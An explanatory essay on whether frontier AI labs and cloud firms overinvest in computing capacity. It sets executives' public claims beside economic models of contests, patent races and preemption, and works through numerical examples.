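# Why Competing Firms May Overinvest in Frontier AI, and What Restrains Such Races

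## The claim that overspending is safer than falling behind

Frontier AI means the most capable artificial intelligence models at a given time and the work of building stronger ones. A small group of companies, usually called labs, does this work, and Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are among the best known. Their models need vast computing power, so the labs and the cloud companies that serve them spend heavily on chips, data centres and power supply. Such spending on long-lived assets is called capital expenditure. *Alphabet's chief investment officer responds to Jefferies warning* (Shontell, 2026) reports that analysts expect the combined capital expenditure of Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft and Meta to exceed $720 billion in 2026, most of it for AI.

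Many economic models predict that rivals competing for the same reward will use up a good part of its value trying to win it. Investors raise a simpler version of this worry when they ask AI executives whether their firms will ever recover the money they spend. The executives usually answer that, for their own firms, spending too much is less dangerous than spending too little.

### What executives have said

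The best-known version of this claim dates from July 2024. On Alphabet's *2024 Q2 Earnings Call* (2024), Barclays analyst Ross Sandler suggested that the industry might have too much computing capacity by the following year and asked what return Alphabet expected. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, replied that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting". Alphabet's quarterly capital expenditure had nearly doubled in a year, from $6.9 billion to $13.2 billion, according to Fierce Network's *Is Google investing too much in data centers for AI?* (2024).

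Pichai argued that surplus capacity would keep much of its value because Alphabet could use it across Search, YouTube and its cloud business for many years. He said failing to be "at the front" would do far more damage, but he gave no figure for it.

The point about surplus capacity is weaker than it sounds. In Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026), finance chief Anat Ashkenazi said that about 60% of the company's 2025 capital expenditure went on servers and the rest on data centres and networking equipment, and that 2026 would look similar. Servers age much faster than buildings, which can last forty years or more, so surplus servers hold their value only if demand catches up soon. Spending has also grown to the point where Alphabet now expects to spend about $200 billion in 2026, and a misjudgement would be much harder to absorb than one in 2024.

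Pichai has since conceded that the industry as a whole may be overinvesting. In a November 2025 interview for the BBC's *Google boss warns 'no company is going to be immune'*, he called the boom rational but with "elements of irrationality", and said that the industry can "overshoot" in cycles like this one. He compared it to the internet, which attracted a lot of excess investment but still proved profound. He thought Alphabet could survive a crash, but not unharmed.

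By February 2026 Pichai was defending the spending again. Early that month he told analysts he expected Alphabet to be short of capacity all year. Two weeks later, at a summit in India, he said the investment "makes sense" and pointed to surging demand for Google's cloud services (Nolan, 2026, *Google CEO Sundar Pichai says AI spending still makes sense*).

Alphabet's position had not changed by October 2026. "By the time you need it, it's too late," said its president and chief investment officer, Ruth Porat (Lake, 2026, *Alphabet President Ruth Porat on how Google is funding AI to win*). Porat was also responding to Chris Wood, a strategist at the investment bank Jefferies, who had argued that cheap Chinese models would take market share and that the boom would most likely end in massive destruction of American capital. Porat thought it illogical that a company could run short of capacity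 because demand was so strong and still fail to earn a return. But this could happen if customers want more computing power than Alphabet can supply at today's prices, and those prices then fall below cost once every rival has finished building.

Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, said in September 2025 that misspending "a couple hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, but that "the risk is higher on the other side". If superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms human intelligence, is possible in three years and a company has built as though it would take five, he argued, that company will be out of position for what he expects to be the most important technology in history. *It’s not just Sam Altman warning about an AI bubble* (Lazarus, 2025) reported these remarks and added that Zuckerberg acknowledged that Meta's own survival does not depend on AI, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic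 have to keep raising money.

In November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a post quoted by PC Gamer that having too little computing power was a bigger and more likely risk to the company than having too much.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, disagrees, at least about how much a lab could lose by overspending. A lab has to order computing power well before it knows its revenue. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026) quotes him as saying that if growth arrives a year late, or if revenue grows fivefold in a year instead of tenfold, "then you go bankrupt". Amodei has accused unnamed rivals of "YOLO-ing", slang for reckless risk-taking, and has said that Anthropic spends somewhat less than some of them. The newsletter writer taekim argued in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that Anthropic had underestimated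 demand and would probably suffer for it.

The claim is more plausible for some firms than for others. A company with a large, profitable business can survive a bad guess, but one that depends on outside funding may not. The executives' wording reflects this, because each limited his statement to his own company or one like it. Pichai was speaking about the risk "for us here". Zuckerberg, quoted by Sherwood News, said that the danger lay in not being aggressive enough, "at least for a company like Meta". Andy Jassy of Amazon said in April 2026 that the returns would be appealing, "at least for Amazon".

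Altman distinguished most sharply between his own firm and the industry. He said in September 2026 that he was not worried about OpenAI's plans but was worried about "the world's compute buildout plans". Kiplinger's *What Tech Leaders Have Said About an AI Bubble* includes both his remark and Jassy's. These executives are defending their budgets, so their statements are poor evidence that the budgets are right. But the statements do show that an executive can believe in the firm's spending while doubting the industry's, and economics has a standard account of how both beliefs can be correct.

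### How a sound choice for each firm can be a bad one for all

That account starts from the prize, the extra profit that goes to the firm or firms that end up leading. Each firm decides how much to spend on winning it, and the result depends on what the others spend. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one per firm, from which no firm can gain by changing only its own choice. The outcome can still be bad for the firms.

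The gap between the two comes from externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on someone other than the decision-maker. One kind that matters especially in races is business stealing, in which one firm gains only what its rivals lose. When a lab spends more and wins a customer from a rival, it counts the customer as a gain and ignores the rival's loss. If the customer is no better served than before, the two labs together have spent more and gained nothing.

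"Overinvestment" therefore means little until someone names the benchmark. Three are in common use:

- **The firm's own return.** A firm overinvests if it would have earned more by spending less while its rivals carried on as they were.
- **The joint profit of all rivals.** Firms overinvest as a group if they would have earned more in total had they all spent less.
- **The welfare of society.** This adds everyone else to the account, including customers who get better products and people who bear any danger that the technology creates.

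Pichai's 2024 claim is about his own firm's return. His remark about overshooting, like Altman's remark about the world's plans, is closer to a claim about the combined profit of all the rival firms.

Spending can fail one of these tests and pass another. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, has cited the biotechnology boom of the 1990s, in which investors in the new drug companies lost money as a group but the world got a couple of life-saving drugs. He did not weigh the drugs against the losses, so his example shows only that the tests can give different answers. A race may also be profitable for every firm in it and still harm society, if the firms' haste creates dangers that other people bear.

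### A race between two firms

Suppose two firms compete for a prize of 100, and each can spend either 40 or 10. They split the prize evenly if they spend the same amount; otherwise, the firm that spends more takes the larger share. The table gives a firm's profit, which is its share of the prize minus its spending, for two ways of dividing the prize.

| Firm spends | Rival spends | Profit if the bigger spender gets 90 and the smaller 10 | Profit if the bigger spender gets 70 and the smaller 30 |
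|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 40 | 0 | 20 |
| 40 | 10 | 50 | 30 |
| 10 | 10 | 40 | 40 |

Under the 90–10 split, if the rival spends 40, the firm earns 10 by matching it and nothing by spending 10. If the rival spends 10, the firm earns 50 by spending 40 and 40 by spending 10. Spending 40 is therefore better whatever the rival does. Both firms do so and earn 10 each, although each would have earned 40 if both had spent 10.

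If either firm cut its spending alone, its profit would fall from 10 to zero, so underinvesting is the greater risk for each firm, as the executives say. Judged by their joint profit, though, the two firms have overinvested by 60. Only a common rule that limits both firms at once would raise their profits from 10 each to 40 each.

With the 70–30 split, neither firm has a reason to race. If its rival spends 40, a firm earns 20 by holding back and 10 by matching. If its rival spends 10, the firm earns 40 by holding back and 30 by outspending it. Low spending is best in both cases, so the executives' claim is false, even though the prize is as large as before and the firms want it just as much.

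Moving from low to high spending costs a firm an extra 30. It raises the firm's share from 50 to the bigger spender's share if the rival is spending little, and from the smaller spender's share to 50 if the rival is spending a lot. In both cases the gain is 40 under a 90–10 split and 20 under a 70–30 split. High spending pays when the gain exceeds 30, which means the bigger spender must get more than 80 of the 100. The size of the prize also matters. If it were 200, a 70–30 split would restart the race, because the extra share would be worth 40.

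Real firms do not know the split in advance. Suppose a firm thinks that the 90–10 split has probability *p* and that otherwise the split will be 70–30. Its expected gain from high spending is 40*p* + 20(1 − *p*), which exceeds 30 when *p* is above one half. A firm that cares only about average profit will therefore spend heavily if it thinks the 90–10 split is more likely than not. If a loss could bankrupt the firm, as Amodei fears for Anthropic, it should require a higher probability.

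In the example, the prize is fixed and only the two firms gain or lose. Suppose instead that the extra 60 of spending gives users benefits worth 100 that the firms cannot charge for. The race still costs the firms 60 in profit, but society as a whole gains 40. If the benefits are worth only 20, society loses 40, and any harm to third parties adds to the loss. Nobody can tell from the firms' accounts alone which case applies.

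Open Magazine's *Zuckerberg Warns China Could Overtake US in AI Race, Urges Faster Buildout* reports that Zuckerberg described AI as perhaps the most competitive industry in history, one where rivals copy breakthroughs within months, and concluded that even a small lead is valuable. But rapid copying could just as well mean that a small lead is worth little. If rivals catch up within months, the leader gets only a few months of extra profit, and the split may be nearer 70–30 than 90–10. A short lead is worth a great deal only if something makes it last, such as customers who don't switch or AI models that help to build their successors. Wood's prediction that cheap models will erode the profits of expensive ones also suggests a smaller prize. The executives' claim therefore depends on how far spending shifts the prize in frontier AI, which calls for evidence about how AI companies and firms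 in earlier races have fared.

### Other explanations for the same spending

Heavy spending by several firms at once does not prove that they are racing. Four explanations fit the broad facts, and more than one may be true:

- **Racing.** Each firm spends more because its rivals do, which is the pressure that Amodei described in December 2025 when he said that competition pushes companies to overextend.
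- **Real demand.** Customers want the capacity and will pay for it, as the $240 billion of contracted orders at Google's cloud business at the end of 2025 suggests, a figure that Gerut (2026), in *Alphabet plans to double capex spending to a possible $185 billion*, reported.
- **Investor exuberance.** Investors expect too much and supply money too cheaply, a suspicion that many of them share: more than half of the fund managers in a Bank of America survey of November 2025 thought AI shares were in a bubble, according to Computing's *Google chief warns of 'irrational' surges*.
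- **Executives' private motives.** The people in charge may gain status, pay or influence from building on a grand scale while shareholders carry most of the losses.

These explanations differ in what would happen if a firm cut back. Where demand is real and profitable, a firm that builds less loses profit whether or not its rivals also cut back. If exuberance or private motives have driven spending too high, the firm's shareholders would gain from a cut even if no rival followed. In a pure race, the firm loses if it cuts alone but gains if its rivals cut too.

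## Patent-race and contest models of how much rivals spend

The two firms in the earlier example could spend only 10 or 40. Real firms can choose any amount, so economists study how much of a prize's value firms use up in trying to win it. They call this rent dissipation, where "rent" means profit beyond what a firm needs to stay in business. Early theorists assumed that competitors would use up all of it. Leininger recalls that some researchers even estimated the waste from such competition by measuring the prize. In 1980 the economist Gordon Tullock used a small model to show that the assumption fails when there are few competitors.

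Recent work on AI builds on Tullock's model and related models. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) use Tullock's formula in their main example to divide profits between two competing firms. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, combines a patent race with a contest for a commercial prize. *The AI investment race*, a 2026 working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, cites both patent-race and contest models.

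### Contests in which spending buys a better chance

In Tullock's contest, a firm's chance of winning equals its share of all the money spent. The chance can equally stand for a share of the prize. Suppose the prize is worth *V*, the firm spends *x*, and its rivals together spend *y*. The firm's expected profit is then

*V* × *x*/(*x* + *y*) − *x*

The firm does best by raising *x* until one more dollar adds exactly one dollar to its expected winnings, which happens when *Vy*/(*x* + *y*)² = 1. If *n* equal firms all do this, then *y* = (*n* − 1)*x*, so each firm spends (*n* − 1)*V*/*n*² and together they spend (*n* − 1)*V*/*n*.

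With three firms and a prize of 90, each firm spends 20 and expects a profit of 10. Together they spend 60, two thirds of the prize. If one firm alone cut its spending to 10, its chance of winning would fall from a third to a fifth and its expected profit from 10 to 8. If it alone raised its spending to 30, its expected profit would fall to about 8.6. But if all three spent 5, each would expect a profit of 25.

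The formula takes for granted that money buys chances in strict proportion. Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, surveys a more general version, in which the chances depend on each firm's spending raised to a power, ε. At ε = 0 money makes no difference, and the higher ε is, the more a lead in spending matters. For values of ε up to 1, equal firms use up ε(*n* − 1)/*n* of the prize:

| Number of equal firms | Share of the prize used up if ε = 0.5 | Share used up if ε = 1 |
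|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 50% |
| 3 | 33% | 67% |
| 5 | 40% | 80% |
| 10 | 45% | 90% |

Extra rivals make each firm spend a little less, but the total goes up.

The power ε plays the same role as the split of the prize in the two-firm example. In that example, one firm could spend four times as much as the other, and racing paid only if the bigger spender got more than 80 of the 100. For that gap in spending, an 80–20 split corresponds to an ε of 1, the 90–10 split to about 1.6, and the 70–30 split to about 0.6.

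So far the prize has been fixed, but a market may grow because firms invest in it. Corchón also allows the prize to grow with spending. Suppose the three firms start from the same prize of 90, but every dollar any of them spends adds 50 cents to it. Each firm then spends 40 instead of 20, and the prize grows to 150. Each firm's profit is still 10. The firms have spent 120 to enlarge the prize by 60, because each gets its share of the growth and also competes for its share of the original 90. Growth in the AI market would therefore not prove that the labs as a group had gained from paying for it.

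### When the biggest spender takes everything

As ε rises without limit, the contest becomes an all-pay auction, in which the highest bidder wins the whole prize and every bidder pays its bid. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996) worked out all the equilibria of this game in *The all-pay auction with complete information*. No firm can settle on a fixed amount to spend. If one firm were sure to spend 30, its rival would spend 31, and so on until the next step cost more than the prize. One of them would then do better to drop out, and the other could win with almost nothing, which would tempt the first back.

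The firms therefore have to be unpredictable. If the prize is worth 100 to each of two firms, each picks an amount at random between zero and 100. A firm that spends 60 wins 60% of the time, so it breaks even on average, as it would with any other amount up to 100. Each firm spends 50 on average, so their combined spending averages 100, the full value of the prize. In a single race, though, they might spend nearly 200 between them, or almost nothing. Baye and colleagues showed that adding more equal rivals leaves the average total unchanged.

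Firms spend much less in total when one values the prize more than the other. Yoon (2017), in *On asymmetry in all-pay auctions*, gives the expected total for two firms as *v*₂/2 + *v*₂²/(2*v*₁), where *v*₁ is what the prize is worth to the stronger firm and *v*₂ what it is worth to the weaker one. With values of 100 and 50, the total is 25 + 12.5 = 37.5. The weaker firm would never spend more than 50, so the stronger firm never needs to. The weaker firm spends nothing half of the time and makes no profit on average, while the stronger firm averages a profit of 50. If both firms had valued the prize at 75, the same 150 combined, together they would have spent 75 on average, twice as much.

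A difference in how much rivals value the prize can also represent a difference in ability. Baye and colleagues point out that a firm with lower costs behaves like one that values the prize more. A lab that can build a given model at half its rival's cost would therefore compete as though winning were worth twice as much to it.

Tullock's milder contest has the same property. With ε = 1, two firms that value the prize at 100 and 50 spend about 33 in total, compared with 50 if both valued it at 100. A third firm would stay out if it valued the prize at less than about 33. Corchón finds that when two firms compete, one that values the prize at more than about 2.4 times its rival's valuation does better by competing than by letting a coin toss decide the winner. Such a firm has little reason to accept a rule that restrains the race by putting both firms on an equal footing.

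### Loury's race against time

Contest models of this kind leave out timing and assume that somebody always wins. In a patent race, firms don't know when anyone will succeed, and spending also brings the expected date of success forward, which may benefit everybody. The standard model comes from *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979).

Each firm pays an amount *x* at the start. This gives it a hazard *h*(*x*), its yearly rate of success if it has not yet succeeded. Its rivals' hazards add up to *a*, and every firm discounts the future at a yearly rate *r*. The first firm to succeed collects *V*, and the others get nothing.

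The probability that nobody has succeeded by year *t* is e^(−(*a* + *h*)*t*), and discounting shrinks a prize won in that year by a factor of e^(−*rt*). Adding up the firm's chances over all future dates gives its expected profit:

*Vh*/(*r* + *a* + *h*) − *x*

The firm spends until the last dollar brings in one dollar. Writing *h*′ for the extra hazard that this dollar buys, the condition is

*Vh*′(*r* + *a*)/(*r* + *a* + *h*)² = 1

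Society has a different interest in the race. It gains when somebody succeeds and does not care who. Let *W* be the value of success to society, which includes the winner's profit, benefits to users and any harm to other people. The expected value of the race to society is *W*(*a* + *h*)/(*r* + *a* + *h*), minus what all the firms spend. One firm's last dollar adds

*Wh*′*r*/(*r* + *a* + *h*)²

to it. The two expressions differ only in that the firm's has *V*(*r* + *a*) where society's has *Wr*. The firm's last dollar is therefore worth less to society than it costs whenever *V*(*r* + *a*) is greater than *Wr*, or

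*W*/*V* < 1 + *a*/*r*

With *r* = 0.05 and *a* = 0.2, the threshold is 5, so the firm spends too much at the margin unless success is worth at least five times as much to society as to the winner.

An example shows why the threshold is so high. Suppose *V* and *W* are both 100, and the firm can raise its own hazard from 0.10 to 0.11 a year. The expected value of its prize rises from 28.6 to 30.6, a gain of about 2, while the expected value to society rises from 85.7 to 86.1, a gain of 0.4. If the extra speed costs 1, the firm buys it and society is worse off by 0.6. Most of the firm's gain is business stealing, because it comes from cases where a rival would have succeeded a little later, and in those cases society gains only from the success coming sooner.

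The threshold rises quickly as rivals get closer to success. If the rivals' combined hazard is 1 a year, so that one of them will probably succeed within about a year, the threshold is 21. If the hazard is 0.02, which means an average wait of about fifty years, the threshold is only 1.4. A leading lab with distant rivals is therefore unlikely to be overspending by society's standard, but a lab whose competitors are a few months behind very likely is, unless the benefits to others are enormous. The test applies to the last dollar spent, taking rivals' spending as given, so a race can fail it and still be much better for society than no research.

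Loury set aside the gap between an innovation's private and social value and still found two kinds of waste. First, for any given number of firms, each spends more than would be best for all of them together. Second, too many firms enter, because each newcomer ignores the losses its entry imposes on the others.

The calculation also treats the firms' chances of success as independent, but labs that train similar models in similar ways will tend to succeed or get stuck together. Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, studied what happens when chances are correlated. If firms can enter freely, correlation leads fewer of them to take part, but each spends more. With a fixed number of firms, spending could rise or fall, because extra effort does more to put a firm ahead of its rivals but success takes longer to arrive on average. When the chances are perfectly correlated, Vickers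 notes, the race is much like one with no uncertainty, which brings it close to the all-pay auction.

### Up-front costs and running costs

In Loury's model, firms pay all their costs at the start, and each firm spends less when more rivals join. In 1980, the economists Lee and Wilde had firms pay a running cost until one succeeds, which reversed this result, so that each firm works faster when more rivals join.

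Vickers's account of the algebra makes it fairly clear why each firm spends more per year when it has more rivals. A firm that succeeds gains the prize but gives up its place in the race, which was still worth something. Extra rivals make that place less valuable, so the firm has more to gain from finishing now. Its total spending could still fall, because the race ends sooner.

Running costs also make a fast race look a bit less wasteful, because when one firm succeeds, its rivals stop paying them and society saves the money. Including these costs in the earlier calculation lowers the threshold by the rivals' combined yearly spending divided by *rV*. If the prize is 100 and the rivals spend a combined 10 a year, the threshold drops from 5 to 3.

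AI labs have both kinds of cost, since they commit to data centres and chips years ahead and pay for electricity and researchers as they go. Vickers tried to combine the two in one model and got no definite answer on how the number of rivals affects each firm's spending. So we can't tell from theory alone whether another well-funded lab would make the existing ones spend more or less, although in both simple models an added rival makes the first success come sooner.

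In 1980, Dasgupta and Stiglitz analysed a race like Loury's in which each firm ignores its own effect on the overall date of discovery. With free entry, each firm then operates at an efficient size, but there may be too many firms or too few. They also studied a race without uncertainty, in which the firm that spends most finishes first. If an established firm moves first and outsiders are ready to enter, the established firm spends the full value of the prize and the outsiders spend nothing. The threat of entry therefore uses up the whole prize, even though an observer would see only one company investing.

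### Why firms may spend too little

The effects described so far all push firms towards overspending, but *W* can be far larger than *V*. One reason is that users often gain more than they pay. If a company sells a drug for 1,000 dollars to a patient who would have paid 50,000, the company receives only the 1,000. Another reason is what economists call knowledge spillovers. Competitors read the papers, hire the researchers and take the product apart, so firms that didn't pay for a discovery get some of its benefit.

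Loury's test shows how large these benefits have to be. With a threshold of 5, a firm spends too little at the margin if it captures less than a fifth of the value it creates, and too much if it captures more. When rivals are so close that the threshold is 21, the firm spends too little only if it captures less than about a twentieth.

Spillovers also weaken the race itself. Suppose that a losing firm can copy the winner and collect an amount *L*. What a firm then stands to gain from beating its rivals is not *V* but *V* − *L*, and the threshold becomes

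1 + (*a*/*r*)(1 − *L*/*V*)

If a copier earns half as much as the winner, the threshold in the running example falls from 5 to 3. If it earns as much as the winner, the threshold is 1. Society's gain is then at least twice *V*, since two or more firms profit from the discovery, so every firm spends too little and would rather wait for another to pay. The fast copying that Zuckerberg described among AI companies would therefore both weaken the race and make *V* smaller relative to *W*.

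Strong evidence shows that research generally benefits others. In *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, Gilbert reports that studies find a higher return from research and development to society than to the firms that pay for it, and he infers that policies promoting innovation can bring large benefits. But this finding is about research as a whole, and a race between close rivals may be an exception. Economists have tried to measure spillovers and business stealing separately in other industries, and their estimates are a better guide than either the average return or the theory.

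### Firms with old profits to protect

The firms in Loury's race start out equal and can lose only what they spend. Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon also have very profitable businesses that AI could damage. In the 1980s, economists disputed whether having such businesses makes a firm spend more or less than a newcomer.

Gilbert and Newbery argued in 1982 that an incumbent has more at stake than a newcomer. Suppose a monopolist earns 100, but if a newcomer gets hold of a rival technology, each firm earns 44, as in a standard textbook model of competition. The newcomer would pay up to 44 for the technology. The monopolist would pay up to 56, because that is what it would lose. It can therefore bid just over 44 and end up about 12 better off than if it had let the newcomer win. The incumbent can outbid the newcomer because competition lowers prices, so two competitors together earn less than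 one monopolist. If the new technology is worse than its own, the incumbent may leave it unused and still gain by keeping it from others.

Uncertainty can reverse the result. *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* (Reinganum 1984), which defends a model first published in 1983, concludes that the incumbent invests less than the challenger and usually loses the race. The model adds to the Lee–Wilde structure an incumbent that keeps earning its old profit until somebody succeeds. If the innovation is so radical that the winner takes the whole market, both firms want the same prize, but only the incumbent gives up an existing profit by succeeding. The incumbent therefore has a reason to go a little slower, since this makes its old profit last longer.

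Vickers proves by contradiction that the incumbent tries less hard than the challenger. Since both face the same costs and the same prize, the incumbent would try at least as hard only if its place in the race were worth no more than the challenger's. But its place must be worth more, because it could match the challenger's effort and still earn its old profit. With several equal challengers, the incumbent is less likely to win than any one of them.

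In Reinganum's model, the incumbent's main motive depends largely on the size of the innovation. Two firms can still compete after a modest improvement, so the incumbent mainly wants to avoid competition. A radical innovation makes the old business worthless whoever wins, so the incumbent's only remaining motive is to delay it. But Vickers thought Reinganum had overstated the role of uncertainty, because the two models also differ in who moves first. Gilbert and Newbery's incumbent can in effect commit to its spending before the challenger does, while Reinganum's firms choose at the same time. An incumbent that could credibly commit first might keep the challenger out even under uncertainty.

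Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, raised another objection. If the winner can sell or license its patent, a newcomer that is better at research can win and then sell the patent to the incumbent, so the incumbent gains nothing by outspending it. Vickers accepted the logic but doubted that it applied often, because competition authorities would probably block a sale that preserved a monopoly.

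Google's search business comes closest to the single incumbent of these models. If AI assistants take some queries and leave search with the rest, Gilbert and Newbery's argument applies, and Google should be willing to outspend a newcomer to keep its position. If assistants replace search altogether, Google has a reason to hold back, by Reinganum's argument, but that reason is weak when rivals are likely to succeed soon. By standing still, Google could hope for about five more years of its old profits at a rival hazard of 0.2 a year, but only six months at a hazard of 2. An incumbent with so little to protect by waiting will behave much like any other competitor, which fits Alphabet's stated fear of falling behind.

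Keeping newcomers out is also expensive if they have several ways in. Vickers shows that a monopolist has to win every one of them, because a newcomer needs only one. In the example above, blocking one route costs 44 and saves 56. Blocking two costs 88 and still saves 56, so the monopolist gives up. A challenger to Google can build a chatbot, a browser or an agent that does the searching itself, and Google seems unlikely to be able to block them all by spending.

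The argument that incumbents will outspend newcomers often fails in cloud computing, which has several large incumbents, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. In the same textbook model, three firms would earn 25 each, and a fourth would bring everyone down to 16. The newcomer gains 16 by entering, but each incumbent loses only 9, so none of them would outbid it alone. Together they lose 27, more than the newcomer gains, so they could profit from a joint venture to keep it out, though each would prefer the others to pay.

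That changes if the new technology is much better than the old. Each incumbent then fears that another incumbent will get it, and Vickers finds that a single incumbent will outbid a newcomer if the cost saving is large enough. AI seems more likely to create this second situation in the cloud, because it adds customers for computing power and each provider can lose them to the other two. Labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, had no older business to protect when they entered, so they are pure challengers in Reinganum's terms and have a strong incentive to invest quickly.

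### When rivals use up the prize

Free entry leads to full dissipation more reliably than any other condition. If any firm could earn 10 elsewhere, firms would enter the earlier Tullock contest, with its prize of 90, until it paid no better than that, which happens when there are three. They would spend 60 on the contest and give up 30 in outside earnings, for a total cost of 90. If firms could earn only 0.9 elsewhere, ten would enter. They would spend 81 and give up 9, again for a total of 90.

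In Loury's model, the number of firms needed to eliminate expected profit depends on the returns to research. If returns diminish from the first dollar, firms keep some expected profit, which approaches zero only as their number grows without limit. If a project has to reach a certain size before it becomes productive, as frontier AI models do, a limited number of firms can be enough to reduce expected profit to zero.

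Firms can together spend more than the prize is worth, on average, if they overestimate how much their own effort will influence the outcome. In *Overconfidence in Tullock contests*, Santos-Pinto and Sekeris (2025) found that such overconfidence always attracts more entrants. But when overconfidence is already high relative to the number of competitors, a further increase makes firms try less hard.

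The models predict much less dissipation when few firms can enter and spending has only a modest effect on who wins. They also predict less when one firm is clearly stronger than the rest, or when losers can copy the winner cheaply. A lead that opens up during a race can also reduce dissipation. In a model of a race with several stages, Vickers found that firms compete hardest when they are level and close to the end, and that a firm that has fallen behind eases off. Total spending therefore depends heavily on when each firm has to commit its money, which these models mostly leave out by having each firm decide once, at the start.

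Very few companies can afford to enter frontier AI, which should protect profits. But the leading labs are closely matched, and many of their executives expect the winners to take most of the market, which should destroy profits. With three equal labs and ε = 1, a third of the prize would remain after the labs' combined spending. If the biggest spender took the whole prize, their combined spending would on average equal its value.

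## Preemption models of how early rivals commit

Rivals can use up the value of a prize by spending too much to win it, as the contest models show, or by spending too soon, even if only one of them ever pays for anything. The economist Yoram Barzel made the second point in 1968. Later economists developed it into models of preemption, in which a firm commits earlier than it would without a rival to get ahead of.

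### The cost of building too early

Suppose an asset is worth 100 on the day somebody builds it. Building it costs 200 today, but the cost falls continuously at 10% a year, and firms discount the future at 10% a year. A firm with no rivals that builds in year *t* earns a present value of

e^(−0.1*t*) × (100 − 200e^(−0.1*t*))

This is highest after about 13.9 years, when the cost has fallen to 50. The firm then makes a profit of 50, which is worth 12.5 today.

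If several firms compete and the first to build gets the whole asset, a firm that plans to wait 13.9 years will lose to one that builds a month earlier, which will lose to one that builds a month before that. The undercutting stops at about 6.9 years, when building costs 100 and the winner makes no profit. Building earlier raises the present value of the asset from 25 to 50, but it also raises the present value of the building cost from 12.5 to 50. The net gain of 12.5 is therefore lost, even though no firm has duplicated another's work.

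Society may still be better off with the race than with the patient single firm, and it is whenever the asset's total value to everyone, including the winner's 100, exceeds 150. If the total is 200, 6.9 years is exactly the right time to build it.

Haddock's *First Possession Versus Optimal Timing* (1986) applied Barzel's argument to land. A group of farmers can earn 200 a year in the East. The potential yield of an empty plot in the West rises by 10 a year and will reach 200 in some future year. The farmers would do best to leave the plot empty until then. But if it belongs to whoever occupies it first, and the discount rate is 10%, someone will move in ten years early, and the losses of those ten years will cancel all the later gains.

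Haddock's preferred remedy is for the state to claim the land and auction it. The winning bidder pays for the expected surplus and then has no reason to hurry. This doesn't work for most inventions, because the state can't auction something nobody can yet describe. A claim that expires, like a patent, at least makes the rush less extreme. In the first example, if the winner kept only half of the asset's value and the public got the rest, rivals would build after 13.9 years, the same time a single firm would have.

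### When the first firm moves

In Barzel's model, the losing firms get nothing, but in most markets a second firm can still enter later and make some money. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, analyzed two firms that watch each other and can each adopt at any time. Hoppe (2002), in *The Timing of New Technology Adoption*, explains their reasoning with two curves, one for the first firm to adopt and one for the second.

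The earlier example needs only one more number to show how this works. A firm alone in the market still has a business worth 100, but two firms in the market have businesses worth 40 each. Once the leader has built, the follower picks the year *t*₂ that gives it the highest value of

40e^(−0.1*t*₂) − 200e^(−0.2*t*₂)

It waits about 23 years, until the cost has fallen to 20, and earns 2 in present value. A leader that builds in year *t*₁ has the market to itself until then, so it earns

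100(e^(−0.1*t*₁) − e^(−0.1*t*₂)) + 40e^(−0.1*t*₂) − 200e^(−0.2*t*₁)

| Year in which the first firm builds | Leader's profit | Follower's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | −5.7 | 2 |
| about 9.2 | 2 | 2 |
| 11.5 | 5.6 | 2 |
| 13.9 | 6.5 | 2 |

Each firm would like to lead in year 13.9. But each knows the other would rather lead in year 13.8 than follow, and the same reasoning applies to every date back to year 9.2. Before then, both would rather follow. So one of them builds in year 9.2, and both end up with a payoff of 2.

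If the firms could commit to dates at the start, one could wait until year 13.9 and keep its 6.5, while the other would still earn 2. Fudenberg and Tirole found that preemption equalises the profits of two firms, but that this result does not generally hold for three or more.

Lower costs for the follower delay the first move. Suppose copying lets the second firm build for three quarters of what the first would pay at the same date. The first move then comes after 10.6 years instead of 9.2, and each firm earns about 2.7. If copying halves the follower's cost, a leader can never earn more than 2 and the follower always earns more than the leader, so each firm wants the other to go first. Neither would choose to lead before year 23. In this example, the race becomes a waiting game once following costs less than about 64% as much as leading.

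Uncertainty about whether a technology works has a similar effect, because the second firm can learn from the first firm's result. With the original costs, the example becomes a waiting game if the chance of success is below about 64%. Hoppe showed that a slightly lower chance of success can leave both firms better off, because neither then has a reason to rush.

Going first has often turned out badly in practice. Hoppe cites work by Golder and Tellis on 50 markets, in which almost half of the pioneers failed and later entrants did better on average. Earlier studies had overstated the pioneers' success because they left out many that had disappeared.

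### When a small lead ends the race

In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues found conditions under which a firm that falls behind, however slightly, should give up at once.

In a simple preemption model, a firm's chance of making a discovery grows with its experience, and the race is profitable for one firm but not for two that both stay to the end. If both work at the same fixed pace, the firm that started first always has more experience, so it is the first to reach the point where continuing pays even if its rival never quits. The follower can see that it will have to drop out then and expects to lose money until it does, so it drops out immediately. A head start of one day is enough to make the follower quit, even though it might have got lucky and made the discovery first if it had stayed.

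This stops being true if the follower can overtake the leader, which it might do by completing an early stage of the research first or by speeding up before the leader notices. Fudenberg and colleagues studied the second possibility in a race over a fixed number of steps. Suppose the prize is 100 and, in each period, a firm can take one step for 5 or two steps for 15. It sees its rival's choice only afterwards.

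If the firms are level with three steps to go, both sprint. Each spends 30 for an even chance of the prize, so together they spend 60 on something that one firm could have finished for 15. If one firm has three steps left and the other four, the follower quits with a probability of 89% and otherwise sprints, while the leader sprints 57% of the time. A firm that is two steps behind quits immediately. Raising the prize makes level firms fight for longer, but a firm two steps behind still quits.

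In a related model without luck, *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) finds that the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. Competition changes the winner's behaviour only in the first stage, if at all.

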